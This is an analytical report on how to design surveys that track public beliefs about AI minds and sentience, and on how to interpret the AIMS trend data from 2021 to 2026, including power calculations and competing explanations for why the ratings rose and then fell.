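A survey has 80% power to detect a change if it would find a statistically significant difference four times in five when the change is real. For two independent waves, each with *n* people, the smallest such change is about:

2.8 × standard deviation × √(2 / *n*)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. The standard errors that Anthis and colleagues report for the AIMS sliders imply standard deviations of about 26 to 31 points. With a standard deviation of 30 and 1,200 people per wave, the smallest detectable change is 2.8 × 30 × √(2 / 1,200), or 3.4 points.

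Weighting makes estimates slightly less precise, because some people's answers count more than others'. After weighting, the 2024 Ipsos sample of 1,099 people provided about as much information as 1,023 people with equal weights. A similar loss would raise the smallest detectable change to about 3.5 points.

A panel can be more precise, because part of the difference between people stays the same in both waves and cancels out. If people's answers in the two waves have a correlation of *r*, the 2 under the square root becomes 2 × (1 − *r*). Since *r* is uncertain, the table shows how many people are needed to detect a 2.5-point change under several assumptions.

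| Design | People needed |
|---|---|
| Two independent samples | 2,260 in each wave |
| Panel, answers correlate at 0.4 | 1,350 who answer both waves |
| Panel, answers correlate at 0.6 | 900 who answer both waves |
| Panel, answers correlate at 0.8 | 450 who answer both waves |

At the GSS return rate, researchers would have to recruit about 1,130 people to end with 900. Even with that loss, a panel with a correlation of 0.6 between waves would require about 2,000 interviews in total, compared with about 4,500 for two independent samples. An online panel might lose more people.

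Yes/no questions are less sensitive than sliders. If 18% say yes in the first wave and each wave has 1,200 people, researchers have 80% power to detect a change only if the share rises to about 22.6% or falls to about 13.8%. Detecting a rise from 18% to 21% would take about 2,700 people per wave, or about 1,100 panel members if their answers correlate at 0.6 between waves. The real correlation may be lower because so many people are unsure.

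Averaging several items makes a score more precise. The standard error in the Ipsos and Prolific comparison implies that the four-slider index has a standard deviation of only about 22 points. With 1,200 people per wave, a survey could detect a change of about 2.5 points in such an index.

Comparisons between age groups need far more people. Adults aged 18 to 34 are about 29% of US adults, or roughly 350 people in a sample of 1,200. Their average has to change by about 6.3 points for the survey to detect it, and that change has to differ from the change among older adults by about 7.5 points for the survey to detect the difference. Researchers who mainly want to study young adults should recruit extra young adults in every wave and weight them back to their share of the population when reporting national results.

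### A complete design

A well-funded tracker could recruit 1,200 new people in the same weeks of every year and invite each sample back one and two years later. If four in five returned each time, each wave would have 1,200 new members, 960 in their second year and 768 in their third, for a total of 2,928 interviews.

The published trend should come only from the new members, because previous waves have not influenced them. The 1,728 returning members would show how individuals had changed since the year before. With a correlation of 0.6, they would be enough to detect an average change of 1.8 points. Comparing the 1,200 new members with the 960 second-year members would reveal a combined effect of dropout and conditioning if it exceeded about 3.6 points. Pooling several years could reveal smaller effects.

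Annual waves are too slow to show how people react to a particular product. The Sentience Institute used its 2021 and 2023 waves to compare opinion before and after ChatGPT became popular, but more than a year passed between them, and other events could have contributed to any change. Companies also rarely give researchers enough notice to run a survey just before a release. A practical solution is to ask 400 new people the core questions every month. Researchers could then compare the two months before a release with the two months after, and detect a change of about 4.2 points. They should decide in advance which releases count as major, or they may be tempted to pick one that coincides with a jump.

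The table lists the parts of the full design, including some that earlier sections explained.

| Part of the design | Threat it reduces | What a survey without it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged core questions, in a fixed order | Effects of wording, order and scoring | A comparable series |
| New sample each year from the same supplier | Changes in recruitment, dropout and conditioning | A trustworthy national trend |
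| Two return interviews | Mistaking brief fluctuations for lasting change | Evidence on who changed and for how long |
| Split-sample test whenever wording changes | A jump caused by the new wording | A link between the old and new series |
| Question about which AI people pictured | A change in the target | A way to tell new products from new attitudes |
| Ratings of a rock, an ant, a dog and an adult | A change in how people use the slider | The best check on a shift that affects every item |
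| Monthly core questions | Mixing the effect of a release with slower change | Evidence on short-term reactions |
| Preregistered invariance tests | Items that drift apart, and analyses chosen to suit the result | Protection against a convenient choice of method |

Preregistration means publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data. For the invariance tests, researchers should list in the plan the items most likely to drift, the size of shift that matters and what they will publish if the scale fails. They should also specify who counts as a young adult and which scores are the main ones.

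Most surveys will have to leave something out. The monthly questions are the first part to cut, because they add 4,800 short interviews a year and address a narrower research question. The return interviews are the next to cut. Without them, researchers can still report that the public's views changed, but not whether the same people changed their views and kept the new ones. The question about which AI people pictured, the comparison entities and the invariance tests cost little in comparison, so even a small survey should keep them.

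For tracking a slow trend, surveying every second year also cuts the number of interviews by almost half, with a smaller loss of sensitivity. Over ten years, eleven annual waves of 1,200 people could detect a steady change as small as about 0.23 points a year, while six waves at two-year intervals could detect one of about 0.29. The less frequent survey would miss a rise that faded within a year, and researchers would take longer to notice a faulty question.

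Moving to a cheaper supplier is a worse way to save money. Pauketat and colleagues roughly estimate that Ipsos costs 40% to 50% more than Prolific and takes about twice as long. The money for 1,200 Ipsos respondents would buy about 1,700 on Prolific, which would lower the smallest detectable change from 3.4 points to 2.9. That half-point improvement is small compared with the 5-point gap between the two samples. A new survey that used Prolific from the start could still track changes among Prolific's users. An existing Ipsos series that switched could not connect its new results to earlier waves without paying for both samples at least once.

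## Reading the trend data from 2021 to 2026

AIMS now spans five years, from a year before ChatGPT's release to November 2026. Sentience Institute's press release on the latest results, *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), lists the dates and sample sizes of the five waves. The mind index in the table is the average of the four sliders.

| Wave | Fieldwork | Respondents | Mind index | Some current AI is sentient: yes |
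|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | November to December | 1,232 | 45.5 | 18% |
| 2023 | April to June | 1,169 | 48.6 | 19% |
| 2024 | November to December | 1,099 | 45.6 | 17% |
| 2025 | November | 1,151 | – | – |
| 2026 | November | 1,344 | – | 17% |

The release gives no slider averages for 2025 or 2026. It does report that more people saw AI as experiencing emotions and having feelings in 2023 than in 2021, and that by 2026 this had "fallen back to 2021 levels".

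The share of people who believe that some current AI is sentient hardly changed between 2021 and 2026. It fell by one point, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true change could be between a 4-point fall and a 2-point rise. Belief did not double after ChatGPT's release, though many people might have expected it to.

### How certain is the rise from 2021 to 2023?

All four sliders rose between the first two waves, but by different amounts. Dividing each change by its standard error gives *z*, the number of standard errors by which the averages differ:

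*z* = (2023 average − 2021 average) / √(SE₂₀₂₁² + SE₂₀₂₃²)

On the slider for having feelings, each average has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 1.27 points. The difference is 2.8 points, so *z* is 2.8 / 1.27, or 2.2. The table applies the same calculation to all four sliders, using the averages and standard errors that Anthis and colleagues published. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if opinion had not changed.

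| Capacity | 2021 | 2023 | Change | *z* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | 62.7 | 67.1 | +4.4 | 4.0 | 0.00006 |
| Being rational | 51.4 | 53.8 | +2.4 | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| Experiencing emotions | 34.3 | 36.8 | +2.5 | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| Having feelings | 33.7 | 36.5 | +2.8 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

Only the rise in thinking analytically is beyond reasonable doubt. Each of the other three changes would just pass the usual 5% threshold if its question were the only one in the survey, but AIMS has many. In their report on the 2023 wave, Pauketat and colleagues compared results for 93 items and indices with those from 2021. Even if nothing had changed, four or five of those comparisons would pass the 5% threshold by chance, on average.

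They therefore applied a false discovery rate correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results called significant. The usual version ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that depends on its rank. Nine of the 93 comparisons passed. The limit for the ninth is 9 / 93 × 0.05, or 0.0048. The *p*-value for thinking analytically is well below that limit, while those for the other three sliders are above it. This matches the 2023 report, where Pauketat and colleagues name only that slider among the significant changes. The mind index also rose significantly.

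Anthis and colleagues, however, report *p*-values below 0.001 for emotions and feelings in the same two waves. A simple comparison of the published averages doesn't reproduce those values. That doesn't prove a mistake, since a different test, such as one that adjusts for respondents' traits, can give a different result. The data are open, so other researchers can rerun the comparison. Until someone does, a rise in the feeling ratings is likely but not firmly established.

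Combining the two feeling sliders adds little information, because people who mark one high tend to mark the other high too. The sliders' average rose by about 2.7 points, and if the two correlate at 0.7, *z* for the pair is about 2.3. For the two thinking sliders, which rose by 3.4 points on average, *z* is about 3.2. The best-supported change after ChatGPT was therefore in how well people believed AI can think.

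### The fall came early

The 2026 press release contrasts the fall in feeling ratings with the growth of AI use and media coverage since 2023. But most of the fall may have happened by the end of 2024, when Pauketat and colleagues found a mind index of 45.6 in the Ipsos sample, almost the same as in 2021 and 3 points lower than in 2023.

The 2024 figure is unweighted, while the earlier slider averages are weighted to the census. This difference probably matters little, because the gap between the Ipsos and Prolific samples in 2024 was 5.0 points both with and without weights.

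With a standard deviation of 22 points for the index, the rise to 2023 and the fall to 2024 are each about three standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation for either. But we can't tell from the index alone which sliders fell. All four may have returned to their 2021 levels. Or the two thinking sliders may have stayed at their 2023 averages, in which case the feeling sliders must have dropped to about 31, which is 3 points below their 2021 level.

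Jacy Reese Anthis, who co-founded the Sentience Institute, told a journalist that AI had become "a personal and political issue" and mentioned low-quality AI content, data centres and job losses (Gault (2026), in *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*). Anthis was explaining the whole shift in attitudes, including greater fear of AI. These concerns can explain the fall in mind ratings only to the extent that people already had them by late 2024. Complaints that spread in 2025 and 2026 could have kept the ratings down, but could not have caused the earlier fall.

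### Why the question formats disagree

From 2021 to 2023, slider ratings rose while answers to the yes/no question on sentience and the four anthropomorphism items showed no clear change. Although these questions sound alike, they differ in the capacities they cover and in what respondents rate, so the flat results don't necessarily mean the sliders were wrong.

The sliders are about "current robots/AIs", so respondents can think of ChatGPT when they answer. Three of the four anthropomorphism items are about the average robot, computer and digital simulation. Someone who was astonished by ChatGPT in early 2023 had no reason to change their view of the average computer. The fourth item names AI but is about intentions. None of the four covers analytical thinking, the slider rating that rose most. Both sets of questions cover emotions, but the anthropomorphism item is about the emotions of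 a simulation, which some people may picture as a flight simulator.

The yes/no question is flat for a different reason. It records only whether a person has crossed the line between doubt and belief, so it misses changes among people who stay on one side. Suppose that 18 of 100 people are convinced AI has emotions and rate it at 90, while the other 82 rate it at 22 on average:

2021: 0.18 × 90 + 0.82 × 22 = 34.2

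If the 82 doubters become slightly less dismissive and move to 25, while nobody changes their answer to the yes/no question, the average becomes:

2023: 0.18 × 90 + 0.82 × 25 = 36.7

These invented figures nearly match the real averages for experiencing emotions, which were 34.3 and 36.8. So the rise could have come entirely from people who still didn't believe that any AI is sentient. An analyst could check this in the published data by plotting the slider answers separately for people who said yes, no and not sure. If the rise was concentrated among people who said no, the results from the two formats would be consistent.

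The claim that "Americans increasingly saw AI as having a mind after ChatGPT" is fair for analytical thinking, doubtful for feelings and wrong for belief in sentience. A newspaper that had seen results from only one of the three question formats could have reported a rise or no change, depending on the format, and been accurate about the question asked.

### An unusual sample in 2023

Random error is easy to calculate, but a wave can also differ from the others because different people took part. The 2023 wave is the only high point in the index, with almost identical values on either side, and the only wave carried out in spring. Opinion may have risen and then fallen, or it may have been stable and the 2023 sample unusual.

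Other AIMS results make the second reading less likely. If the 2023 sample had been generally more excited about AI, many answers should have shifted, yet only nine of 93 comparisons were significant. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI also rose steadily, from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 69% in 2026, so the 2023 figure fits the trend. Any difference in the 2023 respondents would have had to affect their mind ratings but not most of their other answers.

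The 2021 sample is a weaker baseline than its size suggests. It matched the census less closely than later samples did, so it needed heavier weighting. Pauketat and colleagues report that its 1,232 respondents provided as much information as 942 equally weighted people. In 2023, the equivalent figure was 1,109 out of 1,169. A sample that differs from the population on the weighted traits may also differ on traits that weren't weighted.

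The census weights don't cover religion, politics or experience with AI, so analysts could compare these across the waves and then reweight every wave to the same mix. If the 2023 peak shrank, differences in who was sampled would explain at least part of it.

### A new picture of "AI"

People may also have started picturing a different kind of machine when they read "AI", without changing their opinions of each kind. In the 2023 data, respondents rated large language models lower than "robots/AIs" on all four sliders, so the ratings should have fallen if more people came to think of chatbots.

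This fits the direction of the change after 2023, and we can estimate how much of the change it could explain. Ratings for having feelings differed by 4.6 points between the two labels. In Pew Research Center's 2026 survey, 35% of Americans first thought of chatbots, generative AI or language models. If nobody had pictured these in spring 2023, the shift would lower the average by 0.35 × 4.6, or 1.6 points. Some people surely already did, so the effect would be smaller. A return to the 2021 average requires a fall of 2.8 points.

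Changes in what people picture when they think of AI therefore probably explain at most about half of the fall. This estimate assumes that the gap between the labels stayed the same size and reflects what people pictured rather than the supplement's emphasis on risk.

A shift towards picturing chatbots should have lowered ratings between 2021 and 2023, when ChatGPT became famous, but ratings rose. To offset that shift, opinions of particular machines would have had to rise by more than the published averages suggest. A change in what people pictured could still explain the rise if they had previously pictured something they rated even lower than chatbots, such as a robot vacuum cleaner or a voice assistant. AIMS did not include a question about what respondents had in mind, so nobody can find out for the completed waves.

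### Changed meanings

Changes in wording cannot explain the trend, because the slider questions stayed the same except for the year they named. But respondents may have come to understand the words differently. In the 2026 press release, Anthis suggests that people are reconsidering their ideas of humanity and sentience. This would be gamma change, the redefinition of the concept being measured. If it is happening, a feeling score of about 34 in 2026 does not reflect the same opinion as a score of 34 in 2021. In 2021, a respondent may have given a robot some credit for feelings because the question seemed to be about science fiction. In 2026, the same rating could come from someone who talks to a chatbot every day and has decided that its sympathy is mostly imitation.

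The item "thinking analytically" may have become easier to agree with after people watched a chatbot solve problems, but the published averages are only weak evidence of this. Ratings of "thinking analytically" rose by 2.0 points more than ratings of "being rational". If only the underlying attitude had changed and the two items had equal loadings, they should have risen by similar amounts. The difference is about two standard errors if the two sliders have a correlation of 0.7, but only 1.4 if the correlation is 0.3. The feeling sliders rose almost equally. Nobody has published a full invariance test of the waves, and even that test would miss a shift in meaning shared by all the sliders.

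People may also have become less willing to admit that a machine seems to feel something. AIMS respondents say whether most people who are important to them think robots/AIs cannot have feelings, and Gault reports that almost 70% agreed in 2026. Social pressure would be a more plausible explanation if agreement had grown over the same years in which the feeling ratings fell. It would be unlikely to be the main cause if agreement had stayed flat while the ratings went up and down.

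### A real change of mind

The simplest explanation for the rise is that ChatGPT impressed people. By spring 2023 it had been available for about half a year, and AIMS respondents reported significantly more exposure to stories and news about AI than in 2021. This would also explain why the clearest increase was in analytical thinking, since a chatbot demonstrates problem-solving far more openly than feeling.

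The fall is harder to explain by exposure alone. In the 2024 data, people with more exposure to AI tended to give higher mind ratings. According to Pauketat and colleagues, the Prolific sample's greater exposure should have put its mind index 1.4 points above the Ipsos sample's, or about 28% of the gap between the two. If exposure caused higher ratings, the large growth in AI use after 2023 should have raised them further. Perhaps people who already attribute more mind to AI seek it out. Or people's first conversations with a chatbot may impress them and later ones reveal its limits, in which case the relationship between exposure and ratings would depend on how long someone had used it.

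The Sentience Institute's explanation is that people who feel threatened by AI distance themselves from it, partly by denying that it has feelings. Its lead researcher, Janet Pauketat, says that people resist giving sentient AIs moral standing "as if they were already here". Several results fit this explanation. The share who see AI as harmful to people rose from 69% in 2021 to more than 82% in 2026, according to Gault. Over the same period, agreement that sentient AIs deserve respect fell from 75% to 64%, and support for welfare standards fell from 59% to 51%. Respondents also came to see AI as less socially connected to humans.

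This account is worth taking seriously because it connects changes that would otherwise look unrelated, and because the earlier supplement found that people who saw AI as more threatening attributed less mind to language models. It fits the period from 2021 to 2023 less well, because perceived threat and mind ratings both rose. Threat may have become strong enough to lower the ratings only later, or excitement about ChatGPT may have outweighed it at first. But if the account allows ratings to either rise or fall as threat grows, averages alone are not enough to support it. Researchers could use a panel to check whether people who became more worried in one wave lowered their feeling ratings in the next.

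The Sentience Institute's interpretation of the rise has also proved only partly correct. In 2023, the institute announced a significant increase in mind perception and described its results as landmark data from before and after a major year for AI. The full report, however, warned that trends from only two waves "should be interpreted with caution" and left open whether the smaller changes would last. Later waves showed that even the significant increase in mind perception did not last.

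No single explanation fits the whole series. A favourable first impression of ChatGPT most likely caused the rise. The fall probably came from a combination of greater familiarity with AI, a partial shift towards picturing chatbots and perhaps stricter standards for what counts as a feeling. Ranking these causes is a matter of judgement, since the existing data can't separate their effects.

### What other repeated measures found

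The metaphor study by Cheng and colleagues found that metaphors for AI became warmer and more human-like. This appears at first to contradict AIMS, where the mind index fell by 3 points between spring 2023 and late 2024, almost exactly the period the study covers.

The contradiction is weaker than it first appears because the human-likeness score depends heavily on whether a metaphor names a human role. A language model estimates whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of "AI" in each metaphor. "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "he is a teacher" sounds much more natural than "it is a teacher". But a metaphor can name a human role and still deny AI much of an emotional life, as when one participant compared AI to a genius friend who "doesn't have a high emotional capacity".

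The metaphors that became more common were mostly of this kind, such as teacher, friend and assistant. Comparisons to a computer, a search engine or a mirror became rarer. The brain, which stood for human-level thinking and reasoning, is probably the metaphor closest to mind attribution. It made up 10% of answers, and its share did not change significantly. People seem to have changed how they describe AI's place in their lives more than what they think goes on inside it.

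The metaphors' competence score, which reflects how capable and intelligent they make AI sound, fell by 8%, in agreement with AIMS. Chen and colleagues also found a later fall in ratings of language models' cognitive capacities. These results come from different samples and methods, but they all suggest that people became less impressed by AI's thinking after the first excitement. The results agree less about feelings. AIMS shows a fall by 2026, Chen and colleagues found stability over nine months, and the metaphors became warmer, which suggests a rise if anything.

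Repeated measurements of the same people could show how a first impression develops. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. On days 7, 14 and 21, participants answered 22 items about the experience, agency, consciousness and human likeness of the chatbot or the games.

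The main findings were that people who wanted more social contact at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and that those who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends. None of the seven preregistered hypotheses was about whether the average rating would rise or fall over the three weeks, so the study was not designed to test the AIMS trend. It does suggest that if lonely or sociable people start using chatbots first, average ratings among users could change as other people join.

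Guingrich and Graziano's published data could still be used to answer the question about familiarity, because the control group rated word games on the same scale used for Replika. If ratings of Replika fell from week to week while ratings of word games stayed level, the likely reason would be familiarity with the chatbot. If both fell, people were probably just answering differently the second and third time. However, participants could not judge a chatbot they had not tried, so the first rating came after a week of use, when any surge of enthusiasm from the first few days would already be over.

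National polls so far provide little evidence of how mind attribution to AI has changed. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run opinion data on AI are rare and points to two questions that the pollster YouGov repeats twice a year. One asks working Americans how worried they are about automation of their jobs, and the other asks whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. The second is closer to mind attribution, but it asks for a forecast about ability. A person could answer yes while believing that no machine will ever feel anything, and could change their answer without changing their view of any existing AI.

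Adding questions about AI minds to a panel that already follows opinion on AI would be cheaper than running a new survey. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* reports on 1,320 US adults interviewed in June and July 2026. Of these, 1,241 had also taken part in the previous wave in February and March, and they made up 93% of that earlier sample. With so few people lost between waves, researchers could check whether someone who rated AI at 50 for feelings in one wave gave the same rating four months later.
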